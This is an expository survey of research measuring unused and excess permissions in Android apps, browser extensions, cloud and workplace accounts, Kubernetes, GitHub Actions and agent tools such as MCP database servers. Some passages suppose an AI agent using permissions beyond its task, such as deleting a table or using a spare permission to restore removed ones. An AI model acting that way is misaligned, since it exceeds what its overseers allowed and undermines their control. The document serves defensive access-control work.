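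The resulting map listed 1,259 methods with permission checks, about 16 times as many as the documentation. The missing 15% of the API probably matters less than its size suggests, because coverage was close to 100% in classes (groups of related methods) that had at least one check. Most of the gap was in parts of Android where Randoop had triggered no checks. If one of those parts contained a check, the map would lack it, and Stowaway would wrongly flag the permission as unused in any app that needed it only for that call.

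### Finding the calls in an app

Stowaway converts a compiled app back into readable instructions and lists its API calls. A few permissions needed special rules. For example, Android's underlying Linux system enforces the permission to write to a memory card, so that permission never appeared in the log of permission checks. Stowaway assumes an app needs it if the app's text contains "sdcard". Stowaway also cannot tell whether an app reads from a protected database or writes to it, so it assumes the app may do both. And it counts calls in dead code, which never runs. All of these choices make C too large, so Stowaway misses some of the excess permissions.

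Reflection causes errors in the other direction. Code normally names the method it calls, but with reflection the app chooses the method while it is running, perhaps by joining pieces of text into a name. If Stowaway can't work out the name, it misses the call, and the permission for that call looks unused. Of the 900 apps, 545 (61%) used reflection, often for innocent reasons such as coping with names that had changed between Android versions. Stowaway followed pieces of text through the code to see which names they could form, and this resolved every reflective call in 59% of those apps. The researchers dealt with another 117 apps by other means, including examining 21 popular code libraries by hand, which left 105 apps with calls they could not resolve.

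### How many apps asked for too much, and why

Felt and colleagues ran Stowaway on 940 apps and checked the results for 40 by hand. The tool flagged 323 of the other 900, or 35.8%, although the paper's breakdown by use of reflection adds up to only 316. The rate was 32.7% among the 795 apps with no unresolved reflection and 53% among the remaining 105. API calls that Stowaway missed probably explain part of this difference, but developers who write complicated code may also make more mistakes with permissions. Felt and colleagues suspected both causes.

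Stowaway had flagged 42 permissions in 18 of the 40 apps checked by hand. Three of the 42 warnings were wrong, a false-positive rate of 7%, and applying that rate to the 32.7% figure gives 30.4%. This correction is rough because the 7% is a share of warnings, not apps, and an app with three warnings is still overprivileged if one of them is false. Only one of the 18 flagged apps had no excess permissions, which would put the corrected figure at 30.9%. With so few apps checked, the difference doesn't mean much, and the evidence only supports an estimate of about three in ten.

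Of the overprivileged apps with resolved reflection, 56% requested only one extra permission and 94% requested four or fewer. Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that developers were trying to follow least privilege but making mistakes. The mistakes the researchers identified mostly fit that interpretation.

The clearest one involves apps that ask another app to do something for them. An app that wants a photo can ask the phone's camera app to take it. The camera app needs permission to use the camera, but the app that asks does not. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% were doing this. Likewise, 82% of those with an unnecessary internet permission were opening a link in the browser, and 44% of those with an unnecessary permission to make calls were opening the phone's dialler. (The camera app is a deputy in Hardy's sense, though not a confused one.)

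Developers also mixed up permissions with similar names. One permission lets an app see the state of the network, and another lets it see the state of the Wi-Fi connection. Of the apps that requested the Wi-Fi permission unnecessarily, 71% did need the network permission. Some developers copied bad advice from message boards, left in permissions they had used for testing, or asked for permissions that Android had already retired. Of the overprivileged apps, 9% asked for permissions reserved for the phone manufacturer's own software. Android silently refused these, so they were in D but never in G and gave the app no extra power.

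Developers also had a reason to request excess permissions on purpose. Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so a developer who expected to need a permission later was better off requesting it from the start. Felt and colleagues did not estimate how often developers did this.

### Later Android studies and their maps

Excess permissions seem to have become more common as apps aged. Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012), in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, ran Stowaway on 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps with at least three years of history. Of these apps, 25.2% were overprivileged throughout, 19.6% became overprivileged and 11.6% stopped being overprivileged. The overprivileged share therefore rose from 36.8% to 44.8%. The apps added permissions 857 times and dropped them 183 times, and changes in Android itself accounted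 for less than 3% of either. Among apps that came with the phone, which users usually could not remove, 66.1% were overprivileged.

Some of the growth may be measurement error. Stowaway's map came from Android 2.2, which had no permission for near-field communication, the short-range radio behind contactless payments. Yet that permission is among the five that apps most often added when they became overprivileged. Unless someone had extended the map, Stowaway would have flagged the permission as unused in every app that declared it, including apps that used it. Any permission missing from the map looks unused, so newer apps measured with an old map appear more and more overprivileged even if developers behave no differently.

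Later researchers mostly built their maps by analysing Android's source code instead of running tests. This covers more of the system but can misjudge which permission checks a call will reach. A 2018 analysis of Google Play and 16 Chinese app stores used one such map, PScout, and flagged about 65% of the apps on Google Play and about 82% in the Chinese stores for unused permissions. Apps most often had three unused permissions.

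*NATIDROID* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a gap that these maps shared. They covered only the part of Android written in Java, but some permission checks are in a lower layer written in C and C++, such as those for the calls that open the camera and start playing a video from the web. If the video diary app used only these two calls, a Java-only map would flag all three of its permissions as unused, when only one is.

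Li and colleagues' tool found between 449 and 464 API methods, depending on the Android version, whose checks the Java-only maps had missed. They then tested two of the best existing maps, ARCADE and AXPLORER, on 9,475 apps from Google Play. With either map, about 71% of the apps had at least one false alarm. This is easy to misread as 71% of the alarms being false, and a sentence in the paper's own introduction comes close to saying so. The averages per app show a much smaller effect:

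| Map | Unneeded permissions per app, before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCADE | 6.88 | 6.03 | 12% |
| AXPLORER | 4.36 | 3.52 | 19% |

So at most about one alarm in five was false for this reason, and more than 80% of those false alarms concerned the internet access permission. The two corrected maps still differ by about 2.5 permissions per app, three times the size of the correction, so at least one of them must still contain substantial errors. The choice of map matters more than whether it includes the lower layer.

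Li and colleagues also checked 100 randomly chosen apps by hand. They confirmed the excess in 95 by reading the code. For the other five, they deleted the suspect permissions from the manifest, rebuilt the apps and found that they worked as before when tried out. Like any removal test, this one can miss features that people rarely use.

The newest large measurement, from Liao and Xing's *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), is much lower. Of 9,875 apps with at least 10 million downloads, 1,952 (19.8%) declared permissions their code did not use. Liao and Xing checked 30 of the flagged apps by hand and found that 23 were correctly flagged, so the true share may be closer to 15%, before counting any excess the tool missed. They attribute the false alarms mainly to incomplete and outdated permission maps, which were still a problem some fourteen years after PScout appeared. Their tool also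 failed on about 31% of the apps they collected, mostly because large apps took too long to analyse, so the results may not hold for those apps.

| Apps | Permission map | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues: 795 apps from 2010 | Tests of Android 2.2 | 32.7% |
| Wei and colleagues: 237 popular apps, at the end of the study | Stowaway's | 44.8% |
| Google Play in 2018 | PScout | about 65% |
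| Li and colleagues: Google Play and manufacturers' apps | ARCADE or AXPLORER, before correction | about 96% |
| Liao and Xing: 9,875 very popular apps | Older maps, reused | 19.8% |

Unused permissions seem to have been common on Android in every period that anyone has measured. The table can't show whether they became more or less common over time, because the apps, the maps and the rules for deciding which code counts all changed from row to row. The percentage depends so heavily on the method that it is hard to interpret without the map and a hand-checked sample.

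The causes of unused permissions have changed less than the numbers. Of the apps Liao and Xing flagged, 248 still declared a permission that Android had retired years earlier, in version 5.0. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), a review, notes that development tools don't force developers to remove such permissions, and that finding and correcting them takes time developers would rather spend on features. AI models may repeat the problem when they write code. Liao and Xing gave 30 Android programming tasks to three language models and to the coding tool Cursor, and each produced between 46 and 59 instances of code that handled or requested more data than necessary. These counts include storage, logging and other practices as well as permissions. They fell to zero when Liao and Xing included their guidelines in the instructions.

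An app's declared permissions have also become a less reliable guide to the permissions it holds. Since Android 6.0, apps have had to ask the user for sensitive permissions while running, so an app may declare a permission that its user never grants. But Android groups permissions, and after a user approves one in a group, the app can gain others in that group without asking again. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) compared successive versions of 2.24 million apps and found that 17% had gained permissions this way. This shows that G can grow after the only time the user consciously approves it, though the study did not measure whether the apps used the added permissions.

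### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds a function to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or translating pages. Its access can be more sensitive than a phone app's because people do so much in the browser, including banking and email. Chrome extensions declare their permissions in a manifest, much as Android apps do.

Rana and Nagda (2014), in *A Security Analysis Of Browser Extensions*, downloaded about 10,000 of the most popular Chrome extensions and were able to scan 9,558. They compared the permissions in each manifest with the calls in the extension's background scripts, which they took to be the part of the code with access to the browser's protected functions. By their count, 4,602 extensions (48%) asked for more permissions than they used. As with Android apps, the excess was usually small. About 70% of these extensions had one extra permission,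 and 192 had four or more. The true number of extensions with excess permissions was higher, because Rana and Nagda left out permissions they considered harmless, such as showing notifications, in effect giving them a severity weight of zero.

*Are Chrome Extensions Compliant with the Spirit of Least Privilege?* (Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger study, based on data from December 2019. The researchers built their map in much the same way as Felt and colleagues, by generating test extensions with different combinations of permissions, installing them and recording which calls worked. They then analysed all the scripts and web pages inside each extension, not just the background scripts. In their table of results, 55,548 of 136,018 browser extensions (40.8%) complied with least privilege, although the abstract gives 39.8%. The paper also reports 48.3%, which includes Chrome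 apps and themes. The 40.8% figure is better for extensions because themes only change the browser's appearance and hardly ever have permissions, so including them raises the compliance rate.

Some of the unused permissions were sensitive. Of 18,991 extensions with permission to read or change cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, 12,174 (64%) had no code that did so. Of 15,602 with permission to observe web traffic, 10,667 (68%) had no code to observe it. Developers also seemed confused in familiar ways about which permissions they needed. An extension needs Chrome's "tabs" permission only to read a few details, such as a tab's address and title, and more than 80 functions for working with tabs don't require it.

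Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues counted optional permissions, which an extension declares in a separate list, together with the required ones, so D may again be larger than G. More importantly, they automatically classed an extension as compliant if it declared only permissions for access to websites. An extension that changes the colour of one website but has access to every page its user visits would pass. Website access is among the most powerful permissions an extension can have, so the 40.8% classed as compliant probably includes many extensions with seriously excessive access.

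They also found the opposite mismatch, code that calls a function without the permission for it, in 13,217 extensions. Usually the browser blocks the call. But an extension's scripts can run inside a web page and use permissions that the user gave to the page. If someone has let a map website see their location, an extension running on that page can read the location too, without declaring any permission. Because of this ambient authority, a manifest can understate an extension's reach as well as overstate it. On Android, *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) found both mismatches in shopping apps. There were 1,169 cases of declared permissions that the code did not use, but each app also had an average of 7.7 permissions that its code could use and its manifest did not declare, often because of third-party libraries. If the developer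 later declared one of these, it would count as used, even if only an advertising library used it.

More recent work on extensions has mainly examined what they can access, rather than which permissions their code leaves unused. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) analysed the manifests of 101,414 Chrome extensions from 2022 and identified 4,169 that could read the contents of any request the browser sends, including passwords. Nineteen of these had at least half a million users each. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025) audited 287 extensions in *Analysis of insecure configurations in Chrome Web Store extensions* and judged that many had excessive permissions without a clear reason. In 2026 the privacy company Incogni reviewed 442 extensions with AI features, and Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions* reports that all of them required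 some permissions, in many cases enough to read what was happening on websites. These figures indicate the possible damage, but broad access alone is not evidence of excess permissions, since an extension that checks people's writing has to read it.

### Permissions that an app uses but could avoid

Subtracting C from D finds only permissions that the code never uses, so it misses any permission that the developer used because it was the easiest way to do the job. *Apples and Oranges* (Jana, Erlingsson and Ion, 2015) gives the example of an extension that translates web pages. The extension could insert a script into every page the user visits, which requires access to everything on those pages. Or it could add a "translate" item to the right-click menu, so that the user highlights some text, chooses the item, and the extension sees only that text. The first design uses all of its broad access,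 so Stowaway's method would find nothing wrong with it, yet many users could manage with the second.

Jana and colleagues look for this kind of excess by comparing each app with others that do a similar job. They form these peer groups from information that app stores already have, such as the category a developer chose or the store's list of related items. Within each group they work out how common each permission is. If an app's permission is rarer than some threshold, it counts as unexpected and adds its weight to the app's score:

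score(a) = sum of W(p) over every permission p of app a for which n(p) / n < t

Here n is the number of apps in the group, n(p) is the number with permission p, t is the threshold and W(p) is a severity weight. Jana and colleagues used a threshold of 10% for Chrome and 5% for Android, and weights of 1 for sensitive permissions and 0 for the rest. If one PDF reader in a group of 20 can intercept web traffic, that permission's frequency is 5%, which is below the 10% threshold for Chrome, so it would add one point there.

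They applied this to 44,000 Chrome extensions and more than a million Android apps. Among five PDF readers, two scored 0, one scored 1 and two scored 3. One of the two that scored 3 had permission to intercept web traffic and used it to show advertisements. A Facebook game had permission to install and remove other extensions, and used it to delete any that interfered with the game. The developer could have asked the user to turn off those extensions instead. Reading the code would have shown both permissions as used.

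The method depends on an app's peers requesting fewer unnecessary permissions than the app does. Once a tenth of the group has a permission, it no longer counts as unexpected, even if it is unnecessary. Jana and colleagues describe inserting scripts into every page as a popular way to build a translator, so their own example might well score zero. Conversely, an app with a useful feature that none of its peers offer will look suspicious. The method also works poorly for very small groups. In groups with one to four peers, only about 60% of extensions had no unexpected permissions, compared with about 80% in groups of 10 to 14.

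To test the scores, Jana and colleagues mixed 3,828 extensions that Google had suspended from its store with the same number chosen at random. Extensions with high scores were very likely to be among the suspended ones. This supports the scores less than it seems to, because Google suspended extensions for spam, malice and other breaches of its rules. The result therefore links unusual permissions with bad behaviour, but doesn't show that the extensions had permissions they didn't need. The test may also be partly circular because, according to the paper, Google was already using the technique in its stores to pick out software for attention.

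Comparing peers also brings back the problem that some grants can't be ranked by size. The paper describes three extensions that notify people of events on Facebook. One can read the browsing history, another can read the user's data on Facebook, and the third can read data on every website. Jana and colleagues treat the first as the model for the other two. The third is broader than the second, but the history permission and the Facebook permission each reveal things that the other doesn't, so neither is smaller in Xu's terms. Someone who keeps their browsing private might prefer the extension that reads Facebook data, even though Jana and colleagues rank it lower.

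Comparing an app with similar apps, even perfectly matched ones, can't determine what its task is. Android users complained to Google about a torch app that requested network access, and Jana and colleagues explain that the app needed this access to show advertisements. The permission is excess if the task is only to produce light, but not if it includes funding the app through advertising.

### What the code reveals when a program's actions are fixed

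If the map is complete and the researcher has resolved every call, an app cannot use a flagged permission on any run, whatever its user does. Logs could not establish this. An app as written also can't need a permission that none of its code uses, so N lies inside C, and the flagged set D∖C lies inside D∖N. The method therefore gives a minimum for the unneeded permissions an app declares. Comparison with peer groups may find more, because it can suggest a different design that needs fewer permissions. Real maps have gaps, and each missing entry can make the method flag a permission that the app does use, so the minimum is no longer guaranteed.

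An app's unused permissions are harmless until someone changes the code it runs. An attacker who takes over an extension through a flaw or a corrupted update can use only the permissions it already has, so the unused ones determine how much more harm the attack can do. The developer can also start using a spare permission in an ordinary update. Chrome warns users when an update requests additional permissions, but not when it starts using one they have already accepted.

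An agent can begin using a spare permission without an attacker or an update, because the model writes commands while the agent is working. For the same reason, we can learn little about which permissions an agent will use by reading its code. Stowaway had a smaller version of this problem. Two of its three confirmed false alarms came from apps that ran system commands, where the permission depended on the text of the command and not on the call that ran it. The researchers could read that text in the app and correct their map. An agent's program contains the same kind of call, but not the text of the command.

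The subtraction then becomes misleading, as the reporting agent shows. Suppose an old reporting script and the agent both have the database administrator's 20 permissions. The script contains four fixed queries that need four permissions, so reading the code correctly identifies the other 16 as excess. The agent's program contains one general function that sends whatever query the model writes. That function could require any of the 20 permissions, so C equals D. The method therefore reports 80% excess for the script and none for the agent, even though only the agent might delete a table.

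Code reading is still useful for the fixed parts of an agent system. If an MCP server offers a single tool that fetches this week's orders, its code limits what any model can do through that tool. Skills are harder to assess this way because they mix code with written instructions, and some understate their reach. Peer comparison could be easier to apply to agents, since it needs only a list of permissions and a group of agents with similar jobs. But where an agent can write its own commands or queries, finding out which permissions it uses requires recording what it does, as companies already do with employee accounts.

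## Unused permissions in cloud and workplace accounts

Companies use activity logs to find which of an employee's permissions go unused. Reading code can't show this, because the employee decides what to do each day, but most large systems record which account performed which operation and when. These accounts also matter directly for agents, because some agents work through them.

### Measuring from an activity log

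The measurement has four steps.

1. List the accounts. Cloud providers call them identities. Some belong to people and others, called workload identities, belong to programs.
2. Expand each account's roles and group memberships into individual permissions, which gives G for that account.
3. Choose an observation period and find every permission that the account exercised in it, which gives U.
4. Subtract U from G.

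Administrators rarely grant permissions one at a time. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) explains that they put people into groups and attach policies to the whole group, to keep the number of policies manageable. If one accountant in a group of ten has to approve payments, all ten get that permission and nine may never use it. Such permissions accumulate because organisations change and seldom update their policies.

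Cloud providers offer tools for this, such as Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer, which shows when each policy was last used and can write a new one from an account's recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using it regularly but warns that the new policy may be too strict. For example, the policy could omit access to the reporting agent's archive table, which the agent opens only in January.

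There are two ways to combine the results for many accounts. With Gᵢ and Uᵢ for the granted and used permissions of account i, and n accounts:

- Pooled used share: Σ|Uᵢ| / Σ|Gᵢ|
- Average used share: (1/n) × Σ(|Uᵢ| / |Gᵢ|)

Suppose a clerk has 10 permissions and uses 5, while an administrator has 1,000 and uses 20. The clerk uses 50% and the administrator 2%, for an average of 26%. But if their permissions are pooled, they use 25 out of 1,010, or 2.5%. A pooled figure mostly describes the accounts with the most permissions.

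The unused share also depends on the length of the window. If an account's permissions stay the same, a longer window can only add to U. The average active user in Sanders and Yue's logs performed 66 kinds of action in one month and 168 in sixteen months. If that user had 1,000 permissions, the unused share would be 93% after one month and 83% after sixteen. A permission granted the day before the window closes will nearly always look unused, even if it is necessary.

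Idle accounts, which nobody used during the window, have a used share of zero. Including them is reasonable, since an attacker can take over a forgotten account. But a company can't tell from a combined figure whether it needs to delete idle accounts or narrow overly broad roles.

Wildcards can change the total by orders of magnitude. In Amazon's cloud, a policy that contains "s3:\*" allows every operation on the S3 storage service. To count these operations, a researcher has to expand the wildcard using a list, and the lists differ. *Permissions on the Loose* puts the number at 106 in one passage and 229 in another. When Amazon adds an operation to S3, everyone with the wildcard automatically gets permission to use it, and their unused share rises even though nobody has changed their accounts.

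The share of permissions an account uses should be calculated from the permissions it holds, not from all those in the provider's catalogue. An account that uses 5 of its 100 permissions uses 5% of them. Those 5 are about 0.01% of a catalogue of 40,000, but that figure doesn't measure excess, because it counts permissions the account doesn't have and so can't misuse.

### Microsoft's reports from 2021 to 2024

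The best-known figures come from three Microsoft reports, the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, the *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*. All three cover Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds.

| Report | Sample | Main figures | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Risk assessments at over 150 organisations | More than 90% of identities used under 5% of their permissions | Identities for the 90%, granted permissions for the 5% |
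| 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | 1% of permissions used; under 5% for workload identities | Granted permissions; no method of averaging given |
| 2024 | 209 million identities in customers' clouds | 2% of permissions used; 3% for workload identities | Probably granted permissions, but the wording is unclear |

The two later reports define an inactive identity as one that has used none of its permissions for 90 days. Microsoft did not say whether it measured the share of permissions used over the same 90 days, and the 2021 report gives no time period.

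A graphic in the 2021 report restates its main finding as "95% of permissions are unused", which doesn't follow. Suppose 95 identities have 100 permissions each and use 4, while another five have 2,000 each and use 1,000. Then 95% of identities use under 5% of their permissions, but only 72% of all permissions are unused. The actual figure may well have been 95% or more, but the main finding doesn't establish that.

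In 2023 Microsoft concluded that the gap between granted and used permissions had widened. This is also hard to confirm, because the 2021 figure is the share of identities below a usage threshold, while the 2023 figure is the share of all granted permissions that were used. An overall share of 1% would also have been consistent with the 2021 finding. Between the two reports, the share of workload identities that were inactive doubled to 80%, which would lower the overall figure even if every active account stayed the same.

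More than half of the identities in the 2023 report were what Microsoft calls super admins, people or programs with every permission on every resource. They hold the whole catalogue of permissions, at least within the clouds they work in. A super admin who used 400 permissions would have used 1% of a catalogue of 40,000. By the 2024 report the catalogue had grown to 51,000, so the same work would have used 0.8%.

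It is also unclear how Microsoft calculated its figures of 1% for all identities and "less than 5%" for workload identities. The two are compatible, but workload identities outnumbered people ten to one. If Microsoft averaged over identities, workload identities can't have used more than about 1.1% of their permissions, and "less than 5%" would be an odd way to describe that. If it pooled all the permissions, a few accounts with very broad access could have lowered the overall percentage.

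The 2024 report states that identities used 2% "of the 51,000 permissions granted". The 51,000 can't be the number of individual grants, because 209 million identities would have far more than that. If it is the number of different permissions available and the 2% is a share of it, then all those identities together used only about 1,000 kinds of permission, which seems implausible. Most likely, Microsoft calculated the 2% from the permissions each identity held and included the number of available permissions in the same sentence.

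The apparent improvement from 1% to 2% may come entirely from a drop in the share of idle accounts. The inactive share of workload identities fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023. If workload identities used about 1% of their permissions in 2022, and all of them had similar numbers of permissions, the active 20% used about 5% of theirs. In 2023, workload identities used 3% of their permissions and 60% were active, which again gives 5%. This rough check suggests that the roles of active accounts were as broad as before.

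Microsoft sold a product for finding and removing unused permissions, first called CloudKnox and later Entra Permissions Management, and all three reports promote it. *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published* (Simons, 2023) announced the second report and offered readers a free risk assessment. The organisations in these samples had agreed to an assessment or bought the product, so they may have more or fewer unused permissions than other companies.

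### The Oso and Cyera study

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers workplace applications, such as customer databases, rather than cloud infrastructure. Oso sells software that controls permissions, increasingly those of agents, and did the study with Cyera, a data security company. They analysed 2.4 million workers who held 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of their permissions. Those who took any action used 17% of theirs.

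Both percentages can be right if many accounts were idle. Suppose 100 accounts have 200 permissions each, 75 of them are idle, and the other 25 use 34 permissions each. The active accounts use 17% of their permissions, but all 100 accounts together use only 850 out of 20,000, or 4.25%. The 17% is the better measure of how much broader an employee's role is than the employee's work, because it excludes idle accounts.

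The real split between active and idle accounts is less clear. Oso also reports that only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications, and Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) adds that the other 96 never open the system. If everyone had the same number of permissions, and the active 4% used 17% of theirs, only about 0.7% of all permissions would be used, not the reported 4%. The published definitions don't explain the difference. Active workers may have had several times as many permissions as idle ones, or the 4 in 100 may describe a typical single application while the overall figure covers all applications, including a few that nearly everybody uses.

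An earlier version of the report by Oso defines a permission as a combination of an action and a type of resource, such as editing sales opportunities. In its example, a sales manager has eight such permissions in a system with 500 opportunities. Over 90 days the manager views 15 opportunities and edits 3, which uses two of the eight permissions, or 25%, but only 3% of the records. Opening a single record counts as using the permission to read all of them, so the 4% doesn't include unused access to individual records. Oso and Cyera measured that separately and found that workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

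The data came from Oso's customers, which had already invested in controlling access. Oso's chief executive, Graham Neray, said in the press release *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) that the gap at an average company was "almost certainly worse". That is a guess, and one reason to doubt it is that companies with advanced systems may divide access into many narrow permissions, which would give each worker more permissions to leave unused.

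The press release also calls the study the first empirical measurement of how companies' access is used. Microsoft had published such figures since 2021, and Sanders and Yue had studied a company's logs in 2019, though both looked at cloud infrastructure. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, Neray is open about the commercial motive, which was to show customers how much excess access they had so that Oso could help them reduce it. The 4% may still be right, but an outsider can't check it. Both companies predict that agents would use the other 96%, but data about workers can't show whether they would.

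### Independent studies of cloud programs

Academic researchers seldom get access to companies' logs, so most compare permissions with code, as Stowaway did for Android apps. *Permissions on the Loose* does this for 789 applications written for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. The applications came from public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars. The researchers could use only applications that declared their permissions in the project's own files, which ruled out about 60% of the AWS applications in the programming languages the study covered.

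They found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. Yet of the 538,390 permissions that developers had granted, the code needed only 1,896, so 99.65% were excess. Wildcards explain most of the gap between the two percentages. The 184 applications with wildcards averaged 2,878 permissions each, and the rest averaged about 15. Fewer than a quarter of the applications therefore had about 98% of all the permissions, and the 99.65% figure almost entirely reflects them.

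The researchers counted a permission once for every function that had it. In one of their examples, five functions in a task-management application share a policy with six permissions. The functions need only five of the resulting 30 grants, so the excess is 83%. But each function seems to need a different permission, so the application as a whole would need five of the six, an excess of only 17%. The 83% figure is the right one for an attack on a single function, while 17% is how much the developer could remove without giving each function its own policy.

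To check that the excess permissions were unnecessary, the researchers removed them from five applications and ran the applications again. One could not be deployed. In an emulator of Amazon's cloud, 24 functions worked with the original permissions, and 23 of those still worked with the reduced ones. The researchers attributed the one failure to a call made through third-party code, which their analysis had missed. The sample is tiny, but the experiment directly tested whether permissions were needed, which the log-based studies did not. Twelve of the 789 applications also had permissions they didn't need that could help an attacker avoid detection, for example by switching off logging.

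Third-party applications for Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines, can also have excess permissions. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Take Over the Whole Cluster*, examined all 153 projects listed by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body. They found 51 (33.3%) with excess permissions that might let an attacker who controlled one machine take over the cluster.

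One of these was Kubevirt, which manages virtual machines. It has a component on every machine in the cluster that can modify the other machines' settings. Another component can read every secret in the cluster, although it needs only a few. An attacker on one machine can use the first component's permissions to force the second onto that machine, then use the second's access to steal an administrator's token. Together, these two excess permissions give the attacker control of the entire cluster, which a count of excess permissions would not show.

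*EPScan* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found exploitable excess permissions in 50 of 108 such applications (46%), and 94.6% of the tool's warnings were correct. Gu and colleagues looked for permissions that would be useful to an attacker who had taken over only a pod, a small group of programs within a machine. They therefore counted permissions that Yang and colleagues had not been looking for, so the higher rate doesn't show that the applications got worse.

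### Automated jobs on GitHub

GitHub Actions is a service that runs a project's routine jobs, such as testing new code. A job consists of steps, many of which run code written by third parties. GitHub gives each job a temporary token, and every step can use all of the token's permissions.

In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) studied 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows (files that define such jobs) in the most-starred repositories. They looked up the permissions each step needed in an existing database and called a job overprivileged if any step would receive a permission that only another step needed. They found 5,986 overprivileged jobs, or 46.3%. A job with only one step can't meet this definition, and the researchers left out steps that were missing from the database. Nearly all of the roughly 6,200 jobs with at least two known steps were overprivileged, so the 46.3% mainly reflects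 how many jobs had several steps in the database.

Moazen and colleagues then ran some of the overprivileged jobs and recorded which permissions each step used. Of the 39 jobs that ran successfully, 38 (97%) had at least one step that didn't use all of the job's permissions. But three of the permissions only allow reading things that anyone can read in a public repository. Leaving those out, which in effect gives them a severity weight of zero, reduced the number to 14 (36%). Neither rate applies to GitHub jobs in general, because the researchers chose all 39 from jobs they already considered overprivileged.

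Default settings can also give workflows excess permissions. Moazen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 99.8% of workflows had permission to write to their repository. GitHub made read-only access the default for new organisations in February 2023, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows declared no permissions, and describes these as having full write access by default. That would usually be wrong for organisations created since the change, so the 71.2% measures how often developers rely on the default but not how often the default gives a workflow more access than it needs.

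### Microsoft 365 applications

Third-party applications can also connect to a company's Microsoft 365 account and read or change its mail, files and calendars. Some of their permissions cover every user in the company. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) found more than 8,000 of these applications but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Some app stores don't show permissions before installation, so the researchers tried to install thousands of applications in a test account and succeeded with 432. They added other applications from their university's account and two of Microsoft's catalogues. The dataset is probably the best available, but it isn't a random sample.

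They sorted the applications into 24 topics by their descriptions, then used three statistical methods to find applications with unusual permissions for their topic. All three methods flagged 139 applications, or 13%. One was monday.com, a project management tool, which requests permission to change how every user in the company proves their identity when logging in.

The 13% comes from comparing applications with their peers, so it is not a rate of excess permissions and has the same weaknesses as Jana and colleagues' method for browser extensions. The comparison flagged Brochesia, a tool for remote technical help, because all its permissions were limited to one team, which is good practice but rare. It passed two notification tools that could read people's conversations, because many other notification tools could too. Longo and colleagues also inspected eight flagged applications by hand.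 They concluded that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, although their individual descriptions clearly criticise the permissions of only four. They did not measure which permissions the applications used once installed.

### Why a third of apps can't be compared with 99% of permissions

The findings that a third of Kubernetes applications have excess permissions and that 99% of permissions in the cloud are excess don't show that Kubernetes applications are better managed, because the first is a share of applications and the second is a share of permissions. The same three applications could produce both figures. Suppose two each have exactly the five permissions they need, and the third has 2,000 and needs ten. One application in three has excess permissions, and 1,990 of the 2,010 permissions, or 99%, are excess. The Lambda study found a similar gap in real data,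 since its 47.7% and 99.65% describe the same 789 applications.

To convert one kind of figure into the other, a reader would need to know how many permissions each application has and how many are excess. The definitions would also have to match, and they don't. Yang and colleagues counted an application only if an attacker could exploit its excess permissions, while Microsoft counted any permission an account had not used, including harmless ones and ones it would need later.

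The same percentage can refer to different things. Palo Alto Networks' *Turning Kubernetes Last Access to Kubernetes Least Access Using KIEMPossible* (2025) cites the company's own finding that 99% of cloud users, roles, services and resources had excessive permissions, and assumes that Kubernetes is similar. This 99% is a share of accounts and other entities, not of permissions. An account with one unnecessary permission counts the same as a super admin, so the figure could be 99% even if most permissions were necessary.

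Both kinds of figure are still worth having. Cutting the reporting agent's account to five permissions made the share it didn't need look small, but a count of overprivileged accounts would still include it. That is correct, because the agent could use its one spare permission to restore the ones that were removed.

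## Permissions granted to agent tools and skills

Much of what an agent can do depends on the MCP servers and skills that people add to it. The code for many of these is public, so researchers have tried to compare the permissions each one requests with those its code uses, much as Felt and colleagues did for Android apps. This works fairly well for MCP servers with a narrow purpose, but it doesn't work once an agent can run commands of its own choosing.

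### Database servers that ask for administrator access

In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched 10,862 records of MCP servers in two public collections for servers that use SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They found 272 and could retrieve the code for 254.

1. Read the server's setup instructions and connection settings to find which database permissions it asks its user to provide.
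2. Find the database operations in its code, including fixed queries and code that assembles queries.
3. Put the permissions and the operations into three classes: reading, writing (changing data) and administering (changing the database's structure or its accounts).
4. Flag the server if it asks for a higher class than its code uses.

They flagged 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%). Forty-seven servers explicitly requested root access, superuser access or all privileges, but 31 of them only read and inserted data. A superuser account was recommended for one server whose code only read three tables of metadata.

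Most overprivileged Android apps in Felt and colleagues' study had only one extra permission, whereas a server that requests a superuser account to read three tables gets nearly every permission in the database without needing it. Ma and colleagues suggest that servers get such broad access because giving each one a narrow account requires someone to coordinate settings in the server, its deployment and the database. Many servers instead accept whatever connection details the user already has.

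With only three classes, the measure misses any excess within a class. It would flag the reporting agent's administrator account, but not an account that can read every table, including salaries, because the agent does need read access. The survey also records the access specified in the instructions, though a careful user may supply a narrower account.

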